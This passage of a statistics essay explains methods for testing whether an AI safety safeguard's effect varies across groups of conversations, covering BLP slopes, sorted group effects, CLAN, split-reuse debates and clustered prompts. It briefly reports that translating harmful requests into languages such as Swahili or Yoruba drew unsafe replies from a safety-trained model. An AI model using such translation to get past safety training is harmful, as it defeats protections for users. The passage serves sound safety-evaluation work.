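The model ranks the groups in the correct order, and the slope of 0.5 corrects its exaggerated predictions. For short English requests, the line predicts $-0.0775 + 0.5 \times (-0.50 + 0.155) = -0.25$, which is the true effect.

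The slope is also 0.5 if the model predicts each true effect plus random noise with the same variance as the effects, although this ranking puts many units in the wrong order. To tell these cases apart, Chernozhukov and colleagues multiply the squared slope by the variance of the ranking. This gives the variance in the true effects that the line explains, which is all of the variance for the doubled ranking and half for the noisy one.

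Chernozhukov and colleagues show why the test is necessary by simulating a placebo, a treatment with no effect on anyone. They generated 1,000 observations whose outcomes depended strongly on one attribute, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on half of them, and used it to predict effects. The forest predicted effects that varied with the attribute, though every true effect was zero. A safety team that simply plotted such predictions could easily send engineers to repair a nonexistent failure. The BLP test on the other half found no significant effect or variation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fitted line had an average error 65% smaller than the forest's predictions. When they simulated a treatment whose effect did vary, the line reduced the error by 18%.

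### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong slope

Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that regressing harm on $m_0$, $D$ and $D(r - \bar r)$ without subtracting $p$ from $D$ does not generally give the right slope, even in a simple randomised trial.

Suppose a safeguard has no effect on harm. Half of the conversations are risky, with a harm rate of 0.40, and half are mild, with a rate of 0.10. The ranking wrongly predicts that the safeguard lowers harm by 10 points in mild conversations and has no effect in risky ones. If the ordinary regression omits $m_0$, it fits a single harm rate to all conversations without the safeguard and lets the rate vary with the ranking only among conversations with it. Among those with it, harm rises from 0.10 where the ranking is −0.10 to 0.40 where it is 0, so the coefficient is $0.30/0.10 = 3$. The true slope is 0, and the estimate of 3 comes entirely from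 the difference in risk between the two halves. Including $m_0$ would help only to the extent that it predicts that difference.

Subtracting $p$ solves the problem because $D - p$ averages zero among units with any given attributes. The term $(D-p)(r-\bar r)$ is therefore uncorrelated with everything about the conversation that came before the safeguard, including how risky it was. If all units have the same assignment probability, adding the ranking as a separate term also works. If the probabilities differ, the weights are needed too, because without them a conversation with a 90% chance of getting the safeguard would count only about a third as much as one with a 50% chance.

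### Sorted group effects

The slope describes the whole ranking with one number. To see whether the safeguard fails anywhere, the evaluator cuts the ranking into $K$ slices and estimates the average effect in each:

$$\gamma_k = E[\tau(X) \mid r(X) \text{ in slice } k].$$

The regression is the same as before, except that $\sum_k \gamma_k (D-p)\,1_k$ replaces the $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ terms, where $1_k$ equals 1 for units in slice $k$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging the doubly robust scores within each slice estimates the same effects.

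The table shows what the company would find if its ranking were perfect, its predictions of harm in each group were accurate, and a third of its 8,000 conversations were in the test part. Each fifth of the test part has about 533 conversations.

| Fifth of the ranking | What it contains | Safeguard effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most protected | Short English requests | −0.25 | 0.031 |
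| Second | ¼ short English, ¾ long English | −0.14 | 0.039 |
| Third | ½ long English, ½ Swahili | −0.05 | 0.038 |
| Fourth | ¾ Swahili, ¼ medical | +0.01 | 0.032 |
| Least protected | Medical questions | +0.04 | 0.020 |

The BLP test would easily detect that the safeguard's effect varies, with a slope of 1 and a standard error of about 0.12. The individual groups are harder to identify. No slice consists only of Swahili conversations, and 40% of those conversations are in a slice that appears to get some protection. The reversal on medical questions has a p-value of 0.051 before any correction for testing five slices, compared with 0.00016 when the company named medical questions in advance and used all its data.

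In an earlier numerical example, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that searching for the variation, rather than specifying its form beforehand, lost roughly as much statistical power as halving the sample. They recommend naming any attribute that the evaluator already considers important and using the search for the rest.

### Failures that the ranking hides

A significant slope does not prove that any group is unprotected. If a safeguard lowers harm by 30 points for half of its users and by 10 points for the other half, a perfect ranking has a slope of 1, and a large enough trial will detect it even though both halves benefit. To claim that a safeguard fails for some group, the evaluator has to compare the effect in the least protected slice with zero or with a margin chosen beforehand.

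A slope near zero does not show that the safeguard works equally well for everyone. Chernozhukov and colleagues report that, in many applications they know of, effects seemed to vary with some attribute of interest, but the machine learning search found no systematic difference. The apparent variation may have been due to chance, or the sample may have been too small to detect it.

Small failing groups can disappear inside a slice. Suppose a safeguard raises harm by 10 points in 2% of traffic, and the ranking correctly puts all of these conversations at the very top. The rest of the top fifth, 18% of traffic, has an effect of −0.08. The average effect in that fifth is

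$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.18 \times (-0.08)}{0.20} = -0.062,$$

so the slice containing the failure looks well protected. Even the top 5% of traffic would have an average effect of −0.008.

Examining the top 2% separately would reveal the problem in principle, but in a trial of 8,000 conversations, the test part would contain only about 53 conversations from that 2%. If the safeguard raises their harm rate from 0.10 to 0.20, the standard error of the estimated increase is about 10 points, as large as the increase itself. The model would also have only about 107 examples to learn that this group is different. For rare groups where failure would be serious, such as children or people in crisis, it is much better to name the group and sample it heavily than to rely on a ranking to find it.

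### Choosing a learning method

The simplest way to make a ranking is to train one model of harm with the safeguard and another without it, and subtract. Each model then tries to predict harm well, which is not the same as predicting the effect well. Chernozhukov and colleagues propose training on the effect directly, by choosing functions $b$ and $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{[Y_i - b(X_i) - (D_i - p_i)\,r(X_i)]^2}{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

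On average, the $r$ that minimises this sum is the function closest to the true conditional effects among those the model can represent. In simulations with 500 observations and unequal assignment probabilities, this and a similar method reduced the error of random forests and neural networks by 21% to 44%. Because the sum is noisy, Chernozhukov and colleagues got better results by starting with an ordinary prediction model and using the sum to make small corrections. On real data, this improved their measures of fit by only 5% to 10% and did not change the conclusions.

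No learning method is best for every dataset. In a simulation with 2,500 units and 58 attributes, Imai and Li (2023, *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*) detected real variation in effects 51% of the time with a causal forest (a random forest adapted to estimate effects) and 9% with the lasso (a linear regression that drops weak predictors). In the immunisation trial that Chernozhukov and colleagues analysed, the elastic net, a close relative of the lasso, explained the most variation and a random forest the least. Their analysis covered only 103 of the trial's villages, and simple models often do better with so little data.

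An evaluator should therefore try several methods and choose among them by how well they predict effects within the training part. Choosing the method with the most significant result on the test part would bring back the false positives that the split was meant to prevent. When two methods fit about equally well, Chernozhukov and colleagues report an interval that covers both methods' intervals.

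The ranking doesn't have to come from the trial. Imai and Li's method for a fixed ranking works with any score, even one that isn't an estimate of effects. A safety team could ask its red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave), or a language model, to rate how likely the safeguard is to fail on each opening message. If the ratings were made without using the trial's outcomes, the team can test them on the whole trial without splitting the data. This seems to me clearly worth doing when such ratings are cheap.

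### A vaccination programme that seemed to backfire in some villages

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the procedure to a trial that the government of Haryana, in northern India, ran with a team of researchers to raise vaccination rates. The trial randomly assigned villages to combinations of three measures: mobile phone credit for parents who brought their children, local people who spread word of vaccination sessions, and text reminders. An earlier analysis found that the most effective combination used all three, with phone credit that rose at each visit and messengers whom their neighbours had named as good at spreading information. It was also the most expensive, so the government wanted to know where to use it.

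The analysis compares 25 villages that got this package with 78 that got none of its parts. The outcome is the number of children vaccinated against measles in each village each month, over 12 months. The models could use 36 attributes recorded beforehand. Unlike for a safeguard, a positive effect is good here. Villages without the package averaged 7.3 vaccinated children a month.

| | Elastic net | Neural network |
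|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +2.81 (1.09 to 4.51) | +2.44 (0.85 to 3.98) |
| BLP slope | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.26) | 0.90 (0.69 to 1.11) |
| Effect in top fifth | +13.2 (8.2 to 18.7) | +11.2 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Effect in bottom fifth | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) | −6.6 (−10.4 to −2.8) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, taken as medians over 250 random splits. Both slopes are close to 1 and far from 0, so the rankings appear to predict the effects well. The elastic net estimates imply a rise from 2.4 to about 15.7 vaccinated children a month in the top fifth, and a fall from 12.6 to 4.6 in the bottom fifth. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that parents in the bottom fifth already wanted to vaccinate their children, and that small payments and social pressure undermined this motivation without replacing it.

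This is a published example of an intervention that works on average but does harm in an identifiable group, which is what a safeguard evaluator fears. It also informed a practical decision. The package delivered fewer vaccinations per dollar than no package in the bottom three fifths, but the difference was not significant in the top two fifths.

The evidence for the reversal is much weaker than the p-value of 0.009 suggests. If each split kept villages whole, a third of the data is about 34 villages, of which about eight got the package. A fifth of those 34 is about seven villages, with fewer than two treated on average. Standard errors that allow for correlation between months in the same village are unreliable with so few treated villages. Repeating the split 250 times makes the result less dependent on any one split, but every split uses the same 25 treated villages, and only about five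 of them can be in the bottom fifth of all 103.

The outcome is also the number of children vaccinated rather than the share. If a few treated villages happened to have fewer infants than their comparison villages, the programme could appear to have backfired there, unless the statistical adjustments fully account for village size.

The slope is more credible, because it uses every village in the test part and two quite different learning methods give similar estimates of it. I think the package's effect probably varied a lot, and the reversal is a good reason to run another trial in villages like those in the bottom fifth. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise recommend testing such programmes locally before expanding them. A company that found a similar reversal from two users with the safeguard and five without it should not yet announce that the safeguard harms that kind of user.

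### The dispute over reusing the data

A single split is easy to analyse because the ranking is fixed before the test begins. But it wastes data, and another random split can give a different answer. Statisticians disagree about how to combine the results from several splits.

Chernozhukov and colleagues take the median of the estimates, the p-values, and the lower and upper ends of the confidence intervals across splits. Under weak assumptions, they can prove only that the median p-value is valid once doubled, and that a nominal 95% interval for the typical result across splits has at least 90% coverage. Under a stronger assumption, which they could check only by simulation, neither needs adjusting. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), an early version, adjusted for splitting, but the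 2025 version advises against it because the unadjusted results were already conservative in simulations.

*Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* (Wager, 2024) shows that cross-fitting, which works for doubly robust scores, can fail when used to test a ranking. In this approach, the evaluator divides the data into five folds, tests each fold with a ranking trained on the other four, and pools the five results as if they were independent. When the effect doesn't vary, each ranking fits the noise in its training folds. Those folds are also test folds for the other rankings, so the five results are not independent. Doubly robust scores avoid this problem because errors in their predictions cancel out on average. The ranking determines which units the test compares, so its errors don't cancel out.

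Wager proposes going through the folds in order. The evaluator trains a ranking on fold 1 and tests it on fold 2, then trains on folds 1 and 2 and tests on fold 3, and so on. Each ranking uses only earlier folds, so the evaluator can pool the test statistics, $T_2$ to $T_K$, as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\sum_{k=2}^{K} T_k$$

and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

Wager simulated trials with 1,000 units and ten attributes, and tested whether the effect differed between the top and bottom halves of the ranking. When there was no effect, naive pooling of five folds gave false alarms 9.7% of the time at the 5% level, the median p-value 0.2%, and the sequential test 5.2%. When the effect varied, naive pooling detected the variation 83% of the time, the median p-value 21%, and the sequential test 66%. The median p-value misses more of the variation because it ignores agreement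 between folds. If all five folds point the same way but none is significant alone, the median isn't significant either.

In *Reply to*, a response to their critics, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) object that their method does not take the median over five small folds. They reran Wager's simulation with two-thirds of the data for training, and compared the result from one random split with the median over 100 splits.

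| Method | False alarms, one division | Detections, one division | False alarms, 100 divisions | Detections, 100 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on two-thirds, test on one-third | 5.1% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| Sequential, three folds | 4.7% | 62.7% | 0.03% | 64.7% |
| Naive pooling, three folds | 8.4% | 81.0% | 0.8% | 84.3% |

Chernozhukov and colleagues' own method, in the first row, does twice as well as in Wager's comparison but still misses most of the real variation. Repeating the split makes its results more stable and reduces false alarms, but doesn't increase detections. With the sequential test, repetition both reduces false alarms and increases detections. Repeated naive pooling does best, but they do not expect this to hold generally, because an effect of zero everywhere is unusually easy for a model to learn.

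Imai and Li use only one round of cross-fitting and derive a formula for the extra uncertainty that comes from training on a random sample. They estimate the average group effect that a learning method would produce over all possible training samples of a given size, rather than the effect in groups formed by one particular ranking. In their simulations with 100 to 2,500 units, the 95% intervals from cross-fitting contained the true value 94% to 99% of the time. With 2,500 units, cross-fitting detected variation in 51% of trials, compared with 40% for a single split of the same size.

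Their formula requires the effect to change smoothly with the ranking at each cut-off. Attributes such as language can break this condition. If the company cut its perfect ranking into quarters, every cut-off would fall between two groups with different effects. With a single split, the company can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-offs from the training part, so that a conversation's slice does not depend on the other conversations in the test part.

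The reply also compares the two approaches when an evaluator cheats a little by trying five random seeds (the numbers that determine the split) and keeping the largest estimate. Although the true difference between the halves was zero, the average estimate was 0.14 with Imai and Li's method and 0.03 with the median over 100 splits. Both still had false alarm rates below 2%, so this cheating would mainly exaggerate the effect.

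Imai and Li's reanalysis of a job programme for 722 disadvantaged men shows the risk of relying on one learning method. With a causal forest and cross-fitting, they rejected equal effects across the fifths at the 0.1% level, but with another tree-based method the p-value was 0.80. The causal forest's groups were also in a strange order, since the third fifth gained about $5,300 a year and the fourth lost about $2,600, with both intervals excluding zero.

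Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, uses the data more fully by averaging over many rounds of cross-fitting, so that every unit helps to test the rankings. Fava proves a central limit theorem for these averages, so their errors approach a normal distribution in large samples even though the splits overlap. The main condition is that the trained model converges to some limit as the data grow, but the limit need not be correct and convergence can happen at any rate. The procedure also combines several learning methods, weighting each by how well it predicts effects.

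Fava tested the procedure on an experiment in which a charity offered to match some donors' gifts. Using 6,419 recent donors, the procedure with four learning methods found a difference between the top and bottom thirds, at the 10% level, in more than three-quarters of runs. With two methods and three folds, it found one at the 5% level in about half of runs. The median method almost never found a difference at that level, and the repeated sequential test found one in fewer than 20% of runs with ten folds. Part of the advantage probably comes from combining learning methods, since the competing procedures used one at a time, chosen at random. Nobody knows the true effects in the real data, but the combined procedure also did best in artificial data where the effect varied.

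The theorem does not cover the case where there is no variation to find. The normal approximation can then fail and produce too many false alarms. Fava checked this by shuffling which donors had received the offer, which removes any real effect. With two or three folds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. With five or ten folds and the full sample, it rose slightly above 5% but stayed under 10%. Fava therefore recommends four learning methods and three folds, and offers a more cautious interval for anyone who wants a stronger guarantee.

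### Which method to use

If the ranking comes from outside the trial, the evaluator doesn't need to split the data and should test the ranking on all of it. A single split is the best choice for a company that has hundreds of thousands of conversations, or one that plans to act on a particular ranking, such as by adding a second filter for the conversations at the top. A single split tests that exact ranking, which the averaged methods do not. The company should register the random seed beforehand so that it can't pick one that gives a favourable result.

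For a trial of a few thousand units, I would use the repeated sequential test to decide whether the effect varies at all. In the simulations, it detected variation much more often than the median method and had almost no false alarms. Fava's procedure with three folds is the most promising way to estimate the effect in each slice, provided the evaluator first shuffles the safeguard assignments in their own data many times and confirms that false alarms stay near 5%. Fava also gives a way to calculate how much a p-value might change with new random splits, and suggests at least one repetition for every ten units, or 800 for the company's 8,000 conversations.

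The median method is the safer choice when a false alarm would have serious consequences, such as a public claim that a safeguard harms some group of users, but a null result from it provides very little information. Imai and Li's method suits models that take too long to train hundreds of times, if the effect is unlikely to jump at the cut-offs. Evaluators should register their choice of method before seeing the outcomes, because trying all four and reporting the most significant result removes the protection that each method provides.

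## Describing the failing group

Once tests show that a safeguard fails in part of the ranking, engineers need to know what the conversations there have in common. They can't write a better safety prompt if they know only that those conversations are, for example, in the bottom fifth of a random forest's predictions. Classification analysis (CLAN) is a simple way to describe such a group. The evaluator averages each recorded attribute within the top and bottom slices of the ranking, then compares the averages.

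For an attribute $a(X)$, such as an indicator for English, let

$$\delta_k = E[a(X) \mid r(X) \text{ in slice } k].$$

With $K$ slices, the evaluator estimates $\delta_K - \delta_1$. Every unit's attributes are observed, so the estimate is a difference between two sample averages in the test part. If the units are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_K^2/n_K}$, where $s_k$ is the attribute's standard deviation in slice $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of units in that slice.

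The comparison is worth making only if the earlier tests found that the effect varies. A ranking is calculated from attributes, so its two ends usually differ in those attributes even when the safeguard works equally well for everyone. If a model wrongly predicts that a safeguard fails for new accounts, it will put new accounts at one end, and CLAN will show a highly significant difference in account age. Correcting for multiple tests would not help, because the two groups really do differ in account age, even though the safeguard's effect is the same in both.

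### Which villages the vaccination package helped

In the immunisation trial in Haryana, Chernozhukov and colleagues compared the fifth of villages where the package raised vaccinations most with the fifth where it seemed to reduce them. In a survey before the trial, 13.3% of children in the first group had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, against 24.3% in the second. The estimated difference was −10.6 percentage points (95% interval −15.3 to −5.6), which does not exactly match the two shares because each figure is a median across splits. The neural network's ranking gave a similar difference of −13.1 points.

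Of the 36 attributes, only measures of earlier vaccination differed consistently between the most and least affected villages. Other differences depended on the learning method. With the elastic net, 80% of children in the most affected villages had an immunisation card, compared with 93% in the least affected. With the neural network, the shares were 91% and 93%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

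Chernozhukov and colleagues warn against reading the result causally, because earlier vaccination "could always be proxying for other things". For example, they note that vaccination is particularly low in Muslim-majority villages, where people are thought to distrust the health system. The package may therefore have worked differently because of trust, or because of something the survey didn't measure. The government could still use the result to choose villages if the same pattern holds elsewhere, but it would need to know the cause to redesign the package for the villages where it backfired.

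### The four groups again

Suppose the company's ranking is correct and a third of its 8,000 conversations are in the test part. Each quarter of the ranking then has about 667 test conversations. The table adds an invented attribute, account age, to the earlier example.

| | Most protected quarter | Least protected quarter | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
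| Medical topic | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| Account under a month old | 30% | 40% | +10 points (5 to 15) |
| Harm rate without the safeguard | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.26 (−0.31 to −0.21) |

The company would correctly conclude that medical questions are the problem. In this quarter, the harm rate among conversations without the safeguard was low, so there was little harm to prevent. That could explain an effect close to zero, as in the floor problem, but not an increase in harm.

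In this example, the safeguard works equally well for old and new accounts within each group. The overall 10-point difference between them arises only because new users ask more medical questions.

The first row is more worrying because the safeguard does nothing in Swahili and the comparison misses it. The Swahili conversations fill the third quarter, so the share of English conversations is the same in the first and last quarters. An evaluator who compares only those two would conclude that language doesn't matter. It is better to describe every slice where the effect is near zero or positive. In the third quarter, no conversations are in English and the harm rate without the safeguard is 0.20, so there was plenty of harm to prevent.

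### Attributes made from text

A log usually records language and account age, but the evaluator has to extract topic or tone from the messages. They can label topics with a classifier, use a language model to describe the messages, or cluster the messages' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Any of these methods can supply attributes if the evaluator fixes the labelling rule without seeing the test outcomes and applies it only to text written before the safeguard acted.

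Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) describe *Divisi*, a tool for exploring subgroups. They made attributes from about 38,000 prompts in a safety dataset by clustering the words by meaning, keeping 5,000 clusters, and recording whether each prompt contained a word from each cluster. One cluster contained words about cyberattacks, such as "phishing" and "botnet". They built the clusters without using the safety labels, so attributes like these would be suitable for CLAN.

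By contrast, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) deliberately use outcomes to form groups in *BehaviorBox*. They look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another by combining each word's embedding with the probabilities that both models gave it. This is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but an evaluator would have to form the groups on the training part of the data and test them on the test part.

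Descriptions by a language model need the same separation. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, have a model read some of the texts from two groups and propose themes that distinguish them. A person then scores the remaining texts on those themes without knowing which group each came from. In their setting the texts are a trial's outcomes, but the method adapts easily to opening messages:

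1. In the training part, show a language model opening messages from both ends of the ranking and ask how they differ.
2. Archive the descriptions it proposes.
3. Have people label the opening messages in the test part without seeing their slice, condition or outcome.
4. Compare the labels across slices.

People do the labelling because a model's description may sound convincing without fitting the texts. Tjuatja and Neubig used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name their groups, but had to rewrite some names by hand and discard some groups. Modarressi and colleagues also check how complete the themes are by comparing how well the themes predict a text's group with how well a model predicts it from the full text. If "medical" and "mentions a dose" separate the two ends of the ranking almost as well as the full messages do, the themes miss little of what distinguishes the two groups.

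Some attributes are much easier to label than others. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise groups of online comments. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, but with fewer than 1,000 examples the classifiers barely improved at recognising comments that readers found sad. In a safety evaluation, "mentions a drug" is probably a more reliable label than "the user is in distress".

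### Attributes that go together

Suppose a safeguard fails for questions about mobile payments in any language and works equally well for everything else. Swahili accounts for 20% of conversations and English for the rest. Mobile payments make up 80% of Swahili conversations and 5% of English ones. The failing group is then 20% of traffic, and 80% of that group is in Swahili, compared with 5% of the remaining traffic.

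If the ranking is correct, CLAN finds a 75-point difference in language between its two ends. The difference in topic is 100 points with perfect labels, but shrinks to 70 if the topic classifier is wrong 15% of the time. Language then looks like the better explanation, although it has no effect on the safeguard. The company might pay for a Swahili translation of its safety prompt and see no improvement.

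Simulations show similar problems. *Machine Learning for Staggered Difference-in-Differences and Dynamic Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023) ran CLAN on artificial data with 10,000 units. CLAN correctly identified the attributes that changed the effect, but in one period it also flagged an attribute that did not. In *Heterogeneous Treatment and Spillover Effects under Clustered Network Interference* (2020), correlations of 0.25 and 0.5 between attributes made it harder for a tree-based method to find the true groups.

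The evaluator can sometimes separate two attributes by looking at units that have only one of them. Sivaraman and colleagues found that both replies in the dataset were unsafe for 84% of prompts containing words about both law enforcement and laws. The figure was 80% for all prompts with law enforcement words but only 52% for all prompts with words about laws, so the law enforcement words were the better marker. Regressing the doubly robust scores on both attributes uses the same idea. In the mobile payments example, however, a trial of 8,000 conversations would include only about 320 in English about mobile payments. Regression also cannot account for attributes that nobody recorded.

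### Changing one attribute at a time

A more convincing approach is to change one attribute of stored prompts and run every version with and without the safeguard. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes part of such an experiment. It translated harmful requests from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with safety training. The model gave unsafe replies to none of the 75 English requests and 35 of the 375 translations. The topics were the same in every language, so they cannot explain the gap. These counts exclude requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, because the model cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so its failure to produce them is not evidence of safety.

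The experiment had no version of the model without safety training, so it measured differences in harm but not in the training's effect. Testing the model with and without the safeguard also helps distinguish an effective safeguard from a lack of ability. If a model is too weak in Yoruba to give harmful help, its harm rate will be low in both conditions.

Even a careful edit changes more than the intended attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect models' medical advice, using paraphrases as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for more colourful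 language and all in the smaller of two models.

The paraphrases need to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of words changed from 5% to 60%, the share of altered answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Resampling the original prompt is too weak a baseline. Of 24 comparisons, 14 showed more change than resampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrases did.

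A count of changed answers ignores direction, though. Rewording might make as many replies safer as more dangerous, while translation makes nearly all the changed replies more dangerous. For safeguards, the evaluator should therefore compare the effects themselves. Suppose the company takes 500 short English requests, rewords each in English, translates each into Swahili, and runs all three versions under both conditions:

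| Version | Harm rate without safeguard | Harm rate with safeguard | Safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reworded English | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| Swahili translation | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

Translation weakens the safeguard by 23 points and rewording by 5, so the change of language accounts for the other 18. If the four outcomes compared for each prompt were unrelated, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the 95% interval 11 to 25. This would be good evidence that a Swahili safety prompt is worth trying. If the effect had stayed near −0.20 in Swahili, the company would have needed another explanation, such as the topics that Swahili speakers ask about.

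An English rewording is an imperfect baseline for a translation, because a translation changes every word. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying the models that score replies during training, suggests a better one. It has a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change that attribute back. The company could likewise translate each Swahili version back into English and compare the Swahili with the back-translated English, since both have been through the translator.

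The effect of language alone may also differ from what Swahili speakers experience. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes an attribute's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes whatever usually comes with the attribute. The company needs the isolated effect to decide whether to translate its safety prompt, and the natural effect to know whether its Swahili-speaking users are protected. Average gaps can also hide a few unusual prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which ran the same prompts in many languages, the five largest safety gaps all came from one question about stealing a car.

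### Slice discovery and decoy audits

Machine learning researchers use a separate set of tools, known as slice discovery, to find groups where a model does badly. Typically, they might look for a demographic group for which a toxicity classifier makes many mistakes on comments about that group. These tools don't need a randomised experiment, but they search for a model's errors rather than the effects of a safeguard. In the four-group example, such a tool would flag long English conversations, where the safety prompt helps, and miss medical questions, where the prompt makes the model's answers more dangerous.

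Most of these tools also offer no statistical guarantee. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for instance, measures its success by how often the ten most typical examples of a discovered group belong to a known error group. That shows the search can work, but not how often it reports a group that doesn't exist.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring effects, because it looks for groups of test cases that get worse when developers change a prompt or model. The method groups cases that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed, runs a few from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. On software repair tasks, it found worsened groups faster than testing in random order. This helps developers decide what to test first, but it does not limit false alarms. Model outputs are partly random, so cases selected because they passed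 once will tend to do worse on a second run even if nothing has changed.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tackle false alarms directly with an audit called JANUS. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, then compares error rates with and without each property in one part of the data. To see what chance can produce, the auditor creates decoys by shuffling a property's labels among the examples. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold $t$ is

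$$\frac{(L/K) \times \text{decoys with a difference of at least } t}{\text{real properties with a difference of at least } t}.$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, in held-out data.

In a test with questions that required looking up codes in linked tables, JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to long chains of lookups. On two public benchmarks it confirmed none, although a slice discovery tool found groups there with error rates between 55% and 93%. The second check matters because a difference can shrink in new data. In a related analysis, the difference for one property fell from 36 points to 5.

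The 10% figure is an estimate and is not guaranteed. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real patterns, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in up to 8.5% of audits. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard method for controlling the false discovery rate, did so in at most 1.6% with the same second check. JANUS also missed most moderate differences. With 115 to 160 examples, it found a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its lack of findings on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that errors there are evenly spread.

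An evaluator with a randomised trial can apply the good parts of this design to treatment effects. They can fix a list of properties in advance, compare the average doubly robust score for prompts with and without each property, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and check the properties that remain significant on new data. This would find properties associated with weaker protection, which the evaluator could then test by editing prompts.

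## Whether the tests stay valid for prompts, users and model variants

The statisticians who developed these tests mostly applied them to people and villages, but safety evaluators apply them to prompts, conversations or versions of a model, which are often less independent than they look. For example, a set of 8,000 prompts may consist of rewordings of 80 originals, and a user blocked by a filter may try again a minute later.

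### What the theorems assume

Chernozhukov and colleagues rely on four main assumptions:

- The evaluator knows each unit's assignment probability, which is never 0 or 1.
- The units are independent draws from one population.
- The outcome has a finite variance.
- One unit's assignment does not affect another unit's outcome.

None of these requires the unit to be a patient. Attributes are variables that "characterize the observational units". In the Haryana trial, they included a village's religion, caste and education levels. In a safeguard evaluation, they could be a prompt's language and topic. The errors in a doubly robust score's predictions cancel for any kind of unit, as long as the assignment probability is correct.

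A company running a safeguard trial can easily record the assignment probabilities. The trial has only two conditions, so the company needs to log just one probability per unit. By contrast, Athey, Imbens and Ji point out that technology firms often don't log the probability of showing a particular item, because calculating it takes a lot of computing power when there are many items to choose from.

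The finite-variance condition is also easy to meet when each outcome is recorded as either harmful or harmless. If every assignment probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 and every predicted harm rate is between 0 and 1, every doubly robust score lies between −10 and 10. An outcome such as money lost to fraud needs more care, because a few very large losses can dominate the average.

Independence and the absence of interference are harder to guarantee. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove their results mainly for independent units, but say that the conditions behind their results on repeated splitting probably hold more generally. Their 843 monthly records came from only 103 villages, and they accounted for this in their standard errors. A safety evaluator can do the same for related prompts or conversations if there are enough separate clusters.

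### Prompts made from templates

Suppose the company tests its safety prompt on 8,000 stored prompts instead of live conversations. It writes 80 templates, generates 100 versions of each, and randomly assigns each version to one condition. If the safety prompt works unusually well on one version of a template, it probably works well on the other 99 too, so the 8,000 scores contain less information than 8,000 unrelated ones would.

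Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the scores, $n$ the number of prompts, $m$ the number of versions per template, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of two versions of the same template. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends dividing the number of prompts by it to get an effective sample size. If $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, and the 8,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,345 independent ones. Standard errors are 2.4 times as large as they would be if the prompts were independent.

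This could easily change a conclusion. If 20 of the templates are medical questions, the rise in harm from 0.04 to 0.08 looks like 3.8 standard errors when the company treats the prompts as independent, but is only 1.5 with the correction (a p-value of about 0.12).

Generating more versions of each template adds little to the effective sample size. With 200 versions per template, it grows from 1,345 to only 1,461, and it can never exceed 1,600. Writing another 80 templates would double the effective sample size.

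The relevant correlation is between scores, not harm labels. When the company assigns each version separately, a dangerous template produces harm in both conditions, so its danger cancels out of the comparison. The scores are then correlated only because the safeguard's effect differs between templates. Even a small correlation can reflect large differences. With scores as noisy as those in the invented example, a correlation of 0.05 means the effect has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across templates.

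If the company instead assigns whole templates to one condition, differences in danger between templates no longer cancel, and the loss of precision is much worse. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. With a correlation that high, the company's 8,000 prompts would be worth only about 300 independent ones. The study also compared models with each other. Giving every model the same prompts made that comparison more precise, so a correction for clustering by prompt would have widened the margins of error when they should have narrowed.

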